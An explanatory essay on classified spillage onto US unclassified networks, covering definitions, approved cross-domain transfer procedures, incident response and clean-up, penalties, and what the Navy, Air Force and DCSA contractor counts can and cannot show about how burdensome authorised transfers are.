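# Classified spillage onto unclassified networks and what it shows about transfer friction

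## What a spillage is, and why its frequency might measure transfer friction

A spillage, or spill, is a security incident in which classified information reaches a computer system not authorised to hold it, most often an ordinary office network. For example, someone in a headquarters attaches a Secret briefing to an unclassified e-mail, and within seconds there are copies on the sender's computer, the mail servers and every recipient's machine. Since 2006, US national policy has required government agencies to report, contain and investigate each spillage they learn of.

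The resulting records might also help measure transfer friction, which is the time, effort and delay people who work with secrets face when they have to move information between separate networks in the authorised way. If friction drives people to take shortcuts, and those shortcuts cause spills, then the number of spills might measure how heavy the burden is and how well a strict boundary holds when people are busy. Whether it does depends on what counts as a spillage, what an authorised transfer requires, and what else raises or lowers the number.

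### Levels and networks

The United States classifies information by the harm expected from its disclosure. Executive Order 13526 labels information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The most important of the categories that cut across these levels is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence material under extra handling restrictions.

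The US military keeps the levels on separate networks. *Network Services (NS)*, a fact sheet that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had online in 2009, describes two of them. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic for combat support and gives its users access to the internet. SIPRNet carries command-and-control systems, collaborative planning and other classified applications. A third network, JWICS, serves the intelligence community. *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information or Controlled Unclassified Information* (2014), a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, states that SIPRNet may hold information up to Secret and JWICS up to Top Secret and SCI. SCI may not go onto SIPRNet, even when it is classified only Secret. Of any two networks, the more highly classified is called the high side and the other the low side.

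Many jobs require both SIPRNet and NIPRNet. For example, a planner might write a movement order on SIPRNet and then have to book civilian trucks for it. The haulage firm has no SIPRNet terminal, so the planner sends the booking over NIPRNet, with dates and quantities taken from the order. The planner therefore has two computers, or one screen that switches between two, and alternates between them all day. The Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a short training aid, includes the reminder "Remember which network you are on", which suggests that its readers use more than one.

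A crossing is any movement of information from the high side to the low side. An approved crossing uses the authorised route and goes through the required review. Any other crossing is off-channel, whatever the motive. A lot of the information on a Secret network is unclassified, so a crossing is in itself legitimate and routine. It becomes a spill only when the information is classified above the level the low side is allowed to hold.

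### What counts as a spill

The category dates from June 2006, when the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body chaired by the Department of Defense, issued its *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006), usually cited as CNSS Policy No. 18. John Grimes, then the committee's chair, wrote in the foreword that it acted because national policy offered no guidance for handling spills and because the growing interconnection of information systems was sharply increasing the extent and risk of spills. The second reason is an alternative to friction as an explanation for spills. More links between systems mean more places for a stray file to go and more copies when it gets there, even if transfer procedures never become slower.

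The policy applies to spillage onto an unclassified system, a classified system of a lower level, or a system not accredited for the level in question. It also covers contractor and other non-government systems. The committee referred readers to its separate glossary for the formal definition. The glossary's 2015 edition, as reproduced in the *spillage* entry from NIST, the federal standards institute, defines a spillage as a security incident that results in the transfer of classified information onto a system not authorised to store or process it. The definition includes nothing about who read the information or why it moved.

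The term's scope has also changed. NIST's *contamination* entry gives the 2022 edition, which adds "controlled unclassified information", material such as personal data that is not secret but still needs protection. The Pentagon's 2014 memorandum had already included it. Counting misdirected personal data will make the total larger for reasons unrelated to friction at the edge of a classified network, so "spill" here refers only to classified information.

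A spill differs from a deliberate leak because the person who causes it is usually trying to get work done, not to pass information to somebody. *Frequently Asked Questions on Incidents and Spills*, an official guide archived in 2008, defines a data spill by the system the data landed on, and keeps a separate term, unauthorised disclosure, for intentional exposure to people without permission to see it. The Pentagon later drew a similar line for the gravest cases in a directive of October 2014. The directive, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Leaks Now Termed “Serious Security Incidents”* (2014), groups disclosures to the news media with other grave breaches and excludes ordinary mishandling. But official usage varies, and the training aid for senior leaders calls spillage "a specific kind of leak", so anyone comparing two official documents has to check how each uses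 the term.

The absence of a leaker's motive does not make every spill an accident. The 2014 memorandum requires investigators to sort spills into three categories:

- Willful: the person purposefully disregarded the rules, for example by intentionally bypassing a known security control.
- Negligent: the person acted unreasonably, through carelessness or reckless disregard of procedure.
- Inadvertent: the person did not know, and had no reasonable basis to know, what was happening, for example because the document carried the wrong markings.

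Someone who burns an unauthorised disc to save an hour, and transfers Secret paragraphs along with the file he wanted, belongs in the first category or the second. He intended the transfer but not the disclosure. If transfer friction causes spills, it should cause spills like this one. An inadvertent spill from a wrongly marked document is evidence about marking rather than friction.

A spill also differs from a hack because it needs no attacker. An authorised user puts the information where it should not be. However, Colantuono and Womack warn in *Keep classified information safe*, an undated article for US Air Forces in Europe, that intruders with the right tools may seize spilled material on NIPRNet before anyone realises it is there.

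A spill is also not yet a confirmed compromise. The U.S. Air Force (2022), in its edition of the Pentagon's information security manual, defines a compromise as disclosure to a person who lacks a valid clearance, authorised access or a need to know. The inquiry that follows a suspected spill is meant to establish whether that has happened. Under the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), which put the 2006 policy into effect, officials determine at once whether the information was subject to loss, possible compromise or unauthorised disclosure. A Secret paragraph that reached only two cleared colleagues with a need to know is a spill but may not be a compromise. The Air Force blurs this distinction by instructing its staff to log every spill of classified information as an unauthorised disclosure, however quickly they contain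 it, so the number of disclosures in such a log does not show how often an unauthorised person saw classified information.

### How an approved crossing works

The procedure for cleared contractors is public and unusually detailed. It comes from *Trusted Download*, which the Defense Security Service, now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), wrote under rules of February 2006. Most contractor systems could not tell classified from unclassified content, so everything on a Secret system had to be treated as Secret until whoever wanted to take it out had established otherwise.

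That person must be a "knowledgeable user", trained in the procedure and with a good knowledge of the relevant classification guides. The user first copies the files to be transferred into a new, empty folder, so that nothing else is moved with them. The files must be in one of five simple formats: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. A spreadsheet has to be converted to text. A compiled program cannot be transferred, so the user reviews its source code, moves that as text and compiles it again on the other side. The formats are restricted because information can be hidden in richer ones. A word-processor file may contain tracked changes, comments, hidden text and fragments of deleted passages, and the user has to reveal and read all of them, checking the whole file rather than a sample.

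Slides are worse because converting a slide into an image merges its layers, after which nobody can remove a Secret label hidden beneath an unclassified picture. The user therefore reviews the slides in the original program first, ungrouping everything, stepping through the objects one at a time, and moving or recolouring any that do not show. A hypothetical briefing of 40 slides with a dozen objects on each would have 480 objects to find and look at.

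The user next copies the files to a new disc, write-protects it, checks that it contains only the intended files and compares them with the originals. The files must also be checked as a set, because several unclassified facts can add up to a classified one. The disc is then labelled, and the data, the people involved and the date are recorded in the audit file. The agency still regarded only one method as safe, which was to print the document, have a knowledgeable user read the paper copy, and scan it into the other system.

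Many sites add a second checker. Colantuono and Womack told Air Force staff in Europe to make the transfer in hard copy if they could, and otherwise to have two people check it. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, every file transfer from the secure computing facility to the open one goes through a separate reviewer. The file waits in a holding area that its owner cannot see or change until the reviewer has dealt with it. With a second checker, an approved transfer depends on a colleague's availability as well as the sender's own effort.

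An organisation with heavy traffic between two networks may install a guard, a device that passes only files meeting set rules. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) describes one, X-ARBITOR, that handles office documents, PDF files and structured messages, and supports human review. An earlier guard in the same line could require one or two reviewers, according to CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. A guard takes over the copying and some of the inspection, but somebody still has to read the file if the site requires human review.

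Without a guard, data usually moves on a disc or drive, and the military controls who may write to one. Under the Pentagon's inspection checklist as of June 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), machines on SIPRNet must have writing to removable media switched off by default. An authorising official must approve by name each person who may transfer data from the network, a security manager must keep the list, and there must be written procedures. A contractor's data transfer agent signs DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), and a security officer certifies that the agent has been briefed and knows the guides. Pentagon staff apply for access on Washington Headquarters Services' *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval*. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* has sites log who made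 each download and the name and serial number of the computer that wrote the disc.

Officials acknowledge that transfers are burdensome. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, which announced a faster route in June 2025, Mohseni (2025) described the older practice of burning discs by hand and carrying them between systems as cumbersome. His description covers transfers in either direction between classified and unclassified systems. Friction also varies considerably between users. A user with a guard and a reviewer on call can transfer a file more easily than one who has to find the only approved person in the building.

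### Why spills might reveal the burden

Spills might indicate transfer friction because delays lead people to bypass review. Someone with a deadline wants a file on an unclassified network, but the approved route will take until tomorrow. It is quicker to burn a disc on a machine that still allows it, retype the paragraph into an unclassified e-mail, or describe the matter vaguely and hope that is enough. More people will take these shortcuts when the approved route is slower and the deadline is nearer. Without a review, classified material gets through more often. Some of it is discovered later because files on a shared network stay there for others to find.

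There is evidence that people do take shortcuts. In *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (December 2010), the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency told users that unauthorised transfers by removable media "routinely occur" on classified networks, and gave this as the reason for disabling the capability. The notice gives no count and treats the transfers as an opening for malicious insiders, so it shows that unauthorised transfers were common but not how many were due to mere impatience. Colantuono and Womack recommend using the secure network rather than looking for an unclassified way to "talk around" a classified project, presumably because they had seen people make a habit of it.

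Spillage frequency is also a practical indicator. Off-channel crossings are by nature unlogged, and a survey asking people to admit to them would get poor answers. When somebody notices a spill, however, an inquiry follows into what moved, how, and who handled it. If off-channel crossings occasionally cause spills, counting spills is a reasonable way to start measuring the crossings.

### What goes into the count

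The weakness is that spills have other sources. The official guide of 2008 lists causes, and they go well beyond improper transfers: hidden data left in a document, unreliable labels, fatigue, lack of training, entry of classified data on the wrong system, improper disposal, contaminated files from an outside source. It gives no shares. Still, the list is enough to show what a count of reported spills is made of:

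**Reported spills = (approved crossings × their error rate + off-channel crossings × their error rate + spills with no crossing) × detection share × reporting share**

A route's error rate is the fraction of its crossings that bring across something too highly classified. The first term includes hidden text that a reviewer missed, and the second includes the unauthorised disc. The third covers spills in which no file passed between the networks, such as when someone types a classified figure from memory into an unclassified message. The detection share is the fraction of spills that anyone notices, and the reporting share is the fraction of noticed spills that enter an official record. Their product is the recorded share.

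Friction mainly changes the number of crossings, reducing approved ones and increasing off-channel ones. An invented example shows the effect on the total number of spills. An organisation makes 10,000 approved crossings a year with an error rate of 0.0005, and 200 off-channel crossings with an error rate of 0.02. Another 20 spills a year involve no crossing, and half of all spills are recorded. When the approved route becomes slower, some people stop moving things and others switch to off-channel routes, so approved crossings fall to 6,000 and off-channel crossings rise to 600.

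| | Before | Friction rises | Friction rises and recording falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills from approved crossings | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Spills from off-channel crossings | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Spills with no crossing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All spills | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Recorded share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recorded spills | 14.5 | 17.5 | 14 |

Off-channel spills have tripled, but the recorded count, averaged over many hypothetical years, has risen only from 14.5 to 17.5. If spills occur independently, a yearly count that averages about 15 will commonly vary by four in either direction by chance, so a rise of three in a single year would not be convincing evidence of a change. The increase also disappears if the share of spills that are recorded drops from 0.5 to about 0.41, and at 0.4 the recorded count is slightly lower than before. Such a drop is plausible because management may well tighten the penalties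 for spills in the same month as the transfer rules, and penalties give people a reason to keep quiet.

It is also uncertain whether more friction raises or lowers the number of spills. At these error rates, one off-channel crossing produces as many spills as 40 approved ones. Abandoning 4,000 approved crossings therefore avoids two spills, and 100 new off-channel crossings would cause two. In the example, people make 400 new off-channel crossings, one for every ten abandoned, so spills increase. If they had made fewer than one for every 40 abandoned, spills would have fallen while friction rose, and a reader of the count would have concluded that transfers had become easier. If friction were so high that people stopped moving information altogether, there would appear to be none by this measure.

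At an error rate of 0.02, 588 of the 600 off-channel crossings carry nothing classified, so they break the rules without causing a spill. Spill counts therefore include only a small share of shortcuts, mainly those taken by people who were careless about content.

Two of the formula's simplifications matter for what follows. First, it holds the third term at 20, although people can retype material from memory to avoid a slow transfer, so friction can affect this term even though it appears unrelated to crossings. Second, it applies one recorded share to every route. According to the 2008 guide, spills come to light when the sender realises the mistake or a reader discovers the material. A sender who knowingly bypassed the rules has less reason to report a spill than one whose approved transfer went wrong, so off-channel spills are probably under-represented in the record.

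Breaking the count down by route helps a good deal, because it shows an increase that is hidden in the total. In the example, recorded off-channel spills rise from 2 to 6, or to 4.8 with the lower recorded share. Dividing spills by the number of crossings also helps. Spills from crossings of either kind come to 9 in 10,200 before the change and 15 in 6,600 after it, so the rate per crossing rises by a factor of about 2.6 while the recorded total barely moves. An agency could in principle count approved crossings from administrative records, but it would still have to guess the number of off-channel crossings.

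### What the claim predicts

If the frequency of spills measures transfer friction, a large share of spills should come from information that somebody was moving from one network to the other, whether by disc, by e-mail after a download or by retyping. Unauthorised routes should account for a far larger share of these spills than of the traffic. If most recorded spills instead came from wrongly marked documents and files that were already contaminated when they arrived from elsewhere, that would count against the claim, however many spills there were.

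Spills should also rise when the rules tighten, as long as about the same share of them is recorded. If the new rule physically closes a route, as switching off disc writing does, spills by that route should fall, and the claim holds only if spills by some other route increase. Anyone testing the claim has to name that other route in advance, because otherwise a rise and a fall would both count as confirmation.

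More intense work should have the same effect, since the same procedure is a greater burden when the deadline is an hour away. This prediction is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative, because busy periods also bring more crossings of every kind and more tired reviewers, both of which add spills even if nobody takes a shortcut. A shift towards off-channel routes during the busy period would favour the friction account, as would a rise in spills per crossing that reviewers' mistakes could not explain.

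Finally, if people spill because the approved route is slow, a new and faster link should reduce spills, whereas it should add to them if spills grow mainly because systems have more connections. Volume complicates this test, because an easier route attracts more traffic. In the invented organisation, a guard that doubled approved crossings to 20,000 and ended off-channel crossings would add five spills and remove four, so the total would rise by one even though off-channel spills fell to zero.

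## How spills are found, reported and cleaned up

Anyone testing those predictions has to work from official records. Their contents depend on what the responding officials need to know, which is mostly where the information went, how to get it off the machines and who was responsible.

### The rules in 2026

CNSS Instruction No. 1001, issued by the Committee on National Security Systems in 2008, still sets the national minimum for handling spills. If a spill reaches a private system whose owner has no contract with the government, the agency has to follow the instruction's steps only as far as is practical.

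The Pentagon sets out its procedure in Volume 3 of its information security manual, DoD Manual 5200.01, which replaced an older regulation in February 2012. The changes included an explicit role for security managers in data spills and an optional format for incident reports, according to *DoD Info Security Program Changes* from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. In July 2026, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense had been renamed, listed Volume 3 at Change 4, dated 17 January 2025, in its official *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints the volume word for word and adds Air Force rules, but it uses the Change 3 text of July 2020, so Change 4 may have altered some details. Change 3 dealt only with references, job titles and an expiry clause.

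The contractors' old operating manual, DoD 5220.22-M, is now a federal regulation, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Pentagon's inspection checklist of June 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026), refers inspectors to Part 117, to Volume 3, and to the 2008 instruction and the 2006 policy behind it. Inspectors check that a site has written procedures for reporting incidents, and they ask randomly chosen employees what they would do if they found one.

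### From discovery to isolation

Suppose a logistics officer at a joint headquarters e-mails a colleague a spreadsheet over NIPRNet, and one column contains Secret readiness figures. The mail program fills in a distribution list of 30 people instead of the colleague's name. The message would have been a spill even with the right address, but the wrong one makes 30 copies instead of one. According to the Pentagon's manual, spills happen most often through e-mail, with the classified material either in the message or in an attachment.

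One of the 30 recipients recognises the figures. NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *Network Classified Material Incident (NCMI) Reporting* (2010), an instruction from the commands that defend North American airspace and the US homeland, told users to stop work but leave the computer on and connected, and not to delete or change the message. Deleting it, which would be most people's first reaction, would destroy evidence and leave the other copies in place. The recipient then calls her unit's security manager.

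The instruction also made the finder responsible for proving, with the security manager's help, that the information was classified. The proof could be a paragraph in the source document or the classification guide, or confirmation from the original classification authority, the official responsible for classifying the information. If the information turned out to be unclassified, nobody took further action. Otherwise the unit's security manager had until the end of the first duty day to tell the command's security manager what had been sent, when, by whom and to whom, and whether anyone had forwarded it.

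Under the national instruction, four parties must be told immediately about any evidence of a possible spill: the information owner, the information assurance manager (responsible for computer system security), the local security manager and the incident response centre. The Pentagon's manual adds the original classification authority. It also calls for secure communications wherever possible, presumably because an intruder who read a NIPRNet message about Secret figures in 30 inboxes would know where to look.

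A preliminary inquiry then establishes whether anyone unauthorised could have seen the figures. The time allowed varies by service. Parter (2014), in *Protecting Classified and Sensitive Data*, told Navy users that every spill required this inquiry, to be finished within 72 hours of discovery, with an exception for unclassified information about naval nuclear propulsion. The Pentagon's manual allows ten duty days for an inquiry and permits extensions. An Air Force commander normally has three duty days just to appoint someone to conduct it, so a Navy inquiry could be due before an Air Force one had begun.

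Meanwhile, technicians isolate the message. At NORAD and USNORTHCOM, the network control centre could disconnect affected workstations, lock the accounts of everyone who had received the message, and take any file or web server holding the information off the network. Technicians sent a copy of the message over SIPRNet to the operations centre directing the clean-up, unless it was Top Secret or SCI. The Committee on National Security Systems wants operations to continue as far as possible during the clean-up, so officials must weigh the information's classification level and how quickly it will go out of date against the work that would stop. They must treat every affected disk and server as if it were Secret until they have completed and verified the clean-up.

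### What the inquiry asks

Once officials have established that a spill occurred, a team conducts a formal inquiry. It includes the information assurance manager, the system and local security managers, the information owner, the incident response centre and, where appropriate, law enforcement. The 2008 instruction gives the team fifteen questions, which fall into four groups:

- The information: what it was, its classification and category, whether that classification was correct, and what medium it came from.
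- Its path: when the spill occurred, which servers the information passed through, where it is now, who had access to it, and which systems it affected and how badly.
- Cause and responsibility: what caused the spill, who was responsible, and what investigators did to identify them.
- The response: what people did to contain the spill, whether further inquiry would make any damage worse, and whether the information is being held as evidence.

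Only one of the fifteen questions is about the cause. The team chooses how much detail to give, so "user error" would be enough.

The Pentagon's manual also requires the inquiry to classify the incident as an infraction or a violation. An infraction breaks the rules but did not compromise classified information and could not reasonably have been expected to. A violation compromised information or could have, and the manual associates it with knowing, wilful or negligent conduct. An innocent spill does not clearly fit either category, since an officer who forwards a wrongly marked Secret document may have put it at risk without being careless. The Department of Defense resolved this in its 2014 memorandum by treating every classified spill as a violation, and the Air Force does the same.

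The distinction also applies to contractors' employees working on a military site, because the host's rules cover incidents there. The site sends its findings to the employee's company, with a copy to DCSA, and the company normally decides on any discipline. Part 117 covers contractors at their own premises. DCSA counts their spills as violations too. These spills made up nearly 60 per cent of the violations it recorded in fiscal year 2025, according to *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026).

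### Getting the information off the machines

The national instruction lists seven ways to clean up, which run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Delete the information with the operating system's ordinary command.
2. Relabel the disk or drive at the level of the spilled information and move it to a suitable environment.
3. Remove the information by an approved technical method that makes it unrecoverable.
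4. Erase the operating system, the programs and all data files.
5. Erase the partition tables and drive formats, which organise the space on a disk.
6. Erase and sanitise the whole disk or drive.
7. Give up the disk or drive.

Ordinary deletion is weak because it usually removes only the computer's reference to a file, leaving the contents on the disk until other data overwrites them. Relabelling the equipment as classified destroys nothing, but it takes the equipment away from the people who were using it on the unclassified network.

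The Committee on National Security Systems does not prescribe a remedy for each type of spill. Officials consider how far the information's level exceeds the system's, how sensitive its owner thinks it is, and what replacement equipment and labour would cost. They also consider the effect on operations, any existing agreement between the owner's organisation and the one that spilled the information, and how well the remedy would work. Two offices could therefore choose very different remedies for the same spreadsheet, at very different costs.

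Under the Pentagon's manual, technicians can overwrite a disk contaminated with Secret information or below and return it to service. For Top Secret, SCI and special access programmes (which have their own extra restrictions), the only approved way to remove the information is to physically destroy the disk. The owner may instead keep using the disk if it is reclassified at the higher level.

If a spill happens within space an agency controls, the agency can also put off full sanitisation until the affected systems leave its control, unless the information owner decides otherwise. It must still isolate the spill immediately and keep unauthorised people out, and it may overwrite the affected parts of a disk so that people can go back to work. This is sensible when a mail server is needed the next morning and will stay in a guarded building for years. But it means that some of the cleanup work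 may come long after the incident, perhaps when somebody replaces the server.

The final report is due once the team knows the extent of the spill and exactly where the information is, whether or not sanitisation is complete. It goes to the information owner with recommendations for preventing a recurrence, and the owner and the agency together assess the remaining risk. If the inquiry finds a compromise, the original classification authority has 72 hours to report whether the information should stay classified. The Pentagon aims to complete any full damage assessment within six months.

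### Why the cost varies so much

Suppose five of the 30 recipients each forward the logistics officer's spreadsheet to ten new people, making 80 recipients in all. If a technician spends half an hour on each recipient, who loses four hours' work while the account is locked, the clean-up takes 40 hours of technicians' time and recipients lose 320 hours of work. If the e-mail had gone only to the intended colleague, the figures would have been half an hour and four hours. The officer's mistake and the transfer friction are the same in both cases.

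These hours are invented, but the scale is realistic. Sheldon (2009) wrote *Information discipline requires vigilance* from an Air Force information assurance office in Turkey. He said a spill could easily affect hundreds of systems and users and could take thousands of dollars and hundreds of man-hours to contain. He was urging readers to be careful and gave no individual cases.

Delay makes cleanup harder because most backup systems run overnight or when few people are working. If somebody reports the spreadsheet at five o'clock, technicians may be able to keep it out of that night's backup. By the next morning it may be on backup servers and tapes, some of them stored off site. Unless the technicians find every copy, restoring an old backup could put the Secret figures back on NIPRNet months later.

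Spills can also leave copies on phones and other portable devices outside the office. Under the Pentagon's manual, technical staff should have a proven way of removing Secret information from these devices, but information classified above Secret may require destroying the device, even if it belongs to the employee. Someone whose own phone has received classified information has to tell security officials immediately.

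The cost of a spill therefore depends heavily on how many recipients it reached and how quickly it was discovered. Neither has much to do with how difficult it was to move the information properly, so clean-up spending is a worse indicator of transfer friction than the number of spills.

### Who gets the blame and the bill

In August 2014 the Department of Defense tried to make people take spills more seriously. A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary sorted spills into wilful, negligent and inadvertent, and called the negligent kind "Negligent Discharge of Classified Information", after the military term for firing a weapon through carelessness. Two months later, Parter noted that US Central Command already described spillage as a negligent discharge, and urged the Navy to take it just as seriously.

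If a spill is judged wilful or negligent, commanders may suspend the responsible person's computer account during corrective action, and the person must complete training tailored to the incident before getting it back. If the person has been through a security investigation, the finding is recorded in the personnel security database and sent to the office that judges fitness for access to classified information. The part of the department responsible for the spill, such as a military service or a combatant command, must also pay the network's service providers for cleaning up across the whole network.

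These penalties do not automatically follow an inadvertent spill, although commanders can consider discipline in any case. The logistics officer's e-mail was probably negligent if his spreadsheet had been properly marked Secret, and inadvertent if the source document had no marking and he reasonably relied on that. Between these cases, the finding depends largely on how careful the investigator thinks he was, and his unit would much prefer a finding of inadvertence.

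The Air Force has some safeguards against lenient findings. The investigator cannot be the unit's own security manager, and a separate information protection office has to review the report before the commander closes it. But the commander still appoints the investigator. If doubtful cases tend to be recorded as inadvertent, the records understate negligence and deliberate shortcuts, the categories where spills caused by transfer friction should appear.

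The memorandum has since become part of standing policy through a general instruction on information security, which the Department of Defense (2016) issued in April 2016 and amended in May 2018. In it, the department requires all its components to apply the memorandum's measures and requires commanders to consider action against negligent discharges in proportion to their seriousness.

### What reaches the record

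A spill can be noticed, confirmed and cleaned up without appearing in any central count. Under the Pentagon's manual, an incident is reported to the Director of Security, in the office of the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security, if it is serious in certain ways, such as involving espionage, disclosure in the press, a large quantity of classified information or a possible systemic weakness. Records of other incidents, probably including the spreadsheet, stay with the service or agency concerned, which must be able to retrieve them for inspection. Where investigators have ruled out a compromise, the manual encourages resolving the incident with common sense at the lowest appropriate level.

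The Department of the Air Force asks each local office to keep a running total of incidents for the fiscal year and supply it to its major command on request. The tracker has thirteen columns, including the date of the incident, the date the report was closed, whether the incident was wilful, negligent or inadvertent, the classification level of the information, and the corrective action taken. It has no column for a deadline, the time an approved transfer would have taken, the number of recipients, or whether the information travelled by e-mail, by disc or from somebody's memory.

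One of the tracker's sample entries concerns a résumé containing Top Secret information. According to the entry, someone removed the résumé from a website, and its negligent author received training and lost network access for five days. The entry doesn't include the reason the information was in the résumé, which would matter for the friction claim.

The tracker also allows only one type per incident. A wrongly marked document that someone e-mails over NIPRNet could be a "data spill" or an "improper classification", which includes missing markings that led to mishandling. The number of recorded data spills therefore depends partly on which type the local office chooses.

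The full inquiry report has room for better evidence. Its optional format covers procedural problems and other contributing factors, including how a deficient procedure led to the incident. The examples include vague, weak, outdated or unenforceable procedures, but not slow ones. An investigator could still report a delay, such as the only approved reviewer being on leave an hour before a briefing. Under the manual, managers should also look for systemic shortcomings and not stop at disciplining somebody. But these findings appear only in the text of individual reports, so counting them requires reading every report. The reports contain personal details and information that might help an intruder, so even unclassified ones must be marked as controlled.

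People who deal with spills sometimes discuss causes, and their reports only partly support the friction account. Sheldon named shortcuts as a common cause, along with inadequate procedures and untrained users. But in the same article he wrote that most incidents occur because people remember data they handle regularly and forget that it is sensitive. If he was right, most spills at the time involved no file moving between networks. He gave no figures, and the tracker entry would look the same if someone had retyped the data to avoid a slow transfer.

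### Whether penalties reduce spills or reports

Penalties can discourage reporting. If our logistics officer tells the security manager about his mistake, he risks losing his account, his clearance and his superiors' goodwill, so he might say nothing and hope that nobody looks closely at the column. A recipient risks less, but at NORAD and USNORTHCOM, reporting the message could still get her account locked, along with those of 29 colleagues.

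The case for accountability is also reasonable. Parter argued that spills are largely preventable and amount to negligence, and that they happen mainly because users lack security awareness and ignore the rules for handling data. People can decide to check attachments more carefully. The argument is stronger for wilful spills, since someone choosing between an approved transfer and an unauthorised disc can weigh the penalty. Billing a careless organisation also spares its network provider from paying for the damage, and gives the organisation a reason to invest in training or a faster approved route.

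Concealing a spill is also risky, because any of the 30 recipients might report the e-mail, and an officer who had kept quiet would then look worse than one who had reported it himself. NORAD and USNORTHCOM also made failure to follow the reporting steps punishable under military law. These risks are much smaller for somebody who moved a file by disc to his own unclassified computer, where nobody else may ever see it.

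Neither Parter nor the 2014 memorandum gives figures for spills before and after a penalty, so both effects remain plausible. Totals of recorded spills alone could not distinguish them. Suppose an organisation has 100 spills a year and records half of them. It will record 40 if penalties make people more careful and spills fall to 80, but also if people are no more careful and the share recorded falls to 40%.

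A breakdown by who reported each spill would help show whether senders were hiding their mistakes or being more careful. Senders' reports should fall in either case, but recipients' reports should fall only if senders were being more careful, and otherwise stay about the same. The comparison would be imperfect, because recipients have their own reasons to keep quiet, but it would take little effort. The Air Force's tracker has no column for who found the spill, and none of the fifteen questions in the national instruction covers this.

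## Official counts from the Navy, the Air Force and cleared contractors

Inquiry reports and local trackers mostly stay inside the organisations that write them, so outsiders have to judge how common spills are from the few totals that have become public, usually because an auditor asked for them or somebody gave them to a newspaper. The main totals cover cleared contractors in 2025 and the Navy in 2008. The Air Force also reported an increase for 2003 but gave no number.

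### Cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025

The most recent count is from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA documented 815 contractor security violations that were open at some time during fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). A violation here means a failure to follow the rules for contractors in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information.

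Data spills made up 58.9 per cent of the violations, or about 480. GAO puts improper storage at 11.5 per cent, access breaches and unauthorised disclosures together at 6.5, physical losses at 6.3 and improper physical transfers at 5.6. The remaining 11.2 per cent, about 91 violations, were of other types or still awaiting a decision. If all of these were spills, the total number of spills would be about 571.

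These categories describe what went wrong but not why, so the published figures don't show how many of the 480 were off-channel crossings.

Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, so the count depends heavily on their willingness to report, especially as DCSA reviews only some of their sites each year. Contractors don't always meet their reporting requirements. In September 2025, DCSA's reviewers were tracking 1,032 open "vulnerabilities", or weaknesses in contractors' security programmes, and 137 of these concerned reporting requirements. That category covers several kinds of report, including those on employees' foreign contacts, so the figure is not a count of companies that hid spills.

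DCSA's count also leaves out spills by government offices, such as an Army headquarters or an air base. DCSA oversees contractors for the Department of Defense and 35 other agencies, and GAO cites an estimate that this covers 90 to 95 per cent of the federal government's classified contracts. The count generally excludes spills by contractors' employees working at military sites, where the host's rules apply. It might also miss spills in which a government office e-mails Secret information to a contractor by mistake, because the contractor has to clean up the spill but may have broken no rule.

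### How many of the 480 were new

In its main text, GAO describes the 815 violations as open at some time during the year, but in a note on closure times it describes them as identified during the year. A violation that a company reported in August 2024 and DCSA closed that November would fit only the first description.

The closure times support the first. DCSA took at least 500 days to close two of the violations, so both reports must predate the fiscal year. The 815 therefore include some old cases, and the 480 spills probably do too.

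GAO does not give the number of cases open at the start of the year, so the number of new spills can only be a rough estimate. By the end of September 2025, DCSA had closed 576 of the 815 violations and 239 were still open. If it had also started the year with 239 open cases, only 576 of the 815 would have been new. About 340 of those would have been spills, assuming spills made up the same share of new cases as of all cases. If DCSA had started the year with no open cases, all 480 spills would have been new.

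The true number is probably in between. DCSA took an average of 67 days to close the violations it closed. At 576 closures a year, that pace would leave about 106 open at any one time (576 × 67 ÷ 365). Since 239 were open in September, the backlog seems to have grown during the year. If the year began with 106 open cases, there would have been 709 new violations, including about 420 spills.

The 239 cases still open in September 2025 will be counted again in fiscal year 2026 if GAO or DCSA uses the same method, so adding the two years' totals would count them twice. Slower investigations would also raise the yearly total, even if contractors had no more spills than before.

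Most cases close within a few months. DCSA closed 139 violations within 30 days, 205 in 31 to 60 days, 101 in 61 to 90 days and 131 after more than 90 days. The average of 67 days excludes cases still open, which had been open for about 101 days on average. Counting the time those cases had been open by the end of the year raises the average to 77 days, and it will rise further as they close.

GAO does not break these times down by type of violation, so spills might take more or less time than a document left out of its safe. The times are also measured only from when somebody reports the violation. *DSS ACCESS* (2015), a magazine from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, describes a contractor that noticed in January 2013 that a departing employee had sent company files to a personal e-mail account. The company told the agency in May, after reviewers had found classified information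 in one of the messages. A count based on report dates could easily put such a spill in the wrong fiscal year.

### Spills per facility and per system

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. The full count of 480 spills equals about 38 per 1,000 facilities and 87 per 1,000 classified systems. With the lower estimate of 340 new spills, the rates are 27 and 62.

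One facility may have had several spills, so the first rate does not mean that 3.8 per cent of facilities had one. Facilities also vary greatly in size. One participant in GAO's focus groups of DCSA staff described a site with five people, while the Defense Security Service counted large shipyards among its facilities in 2015.

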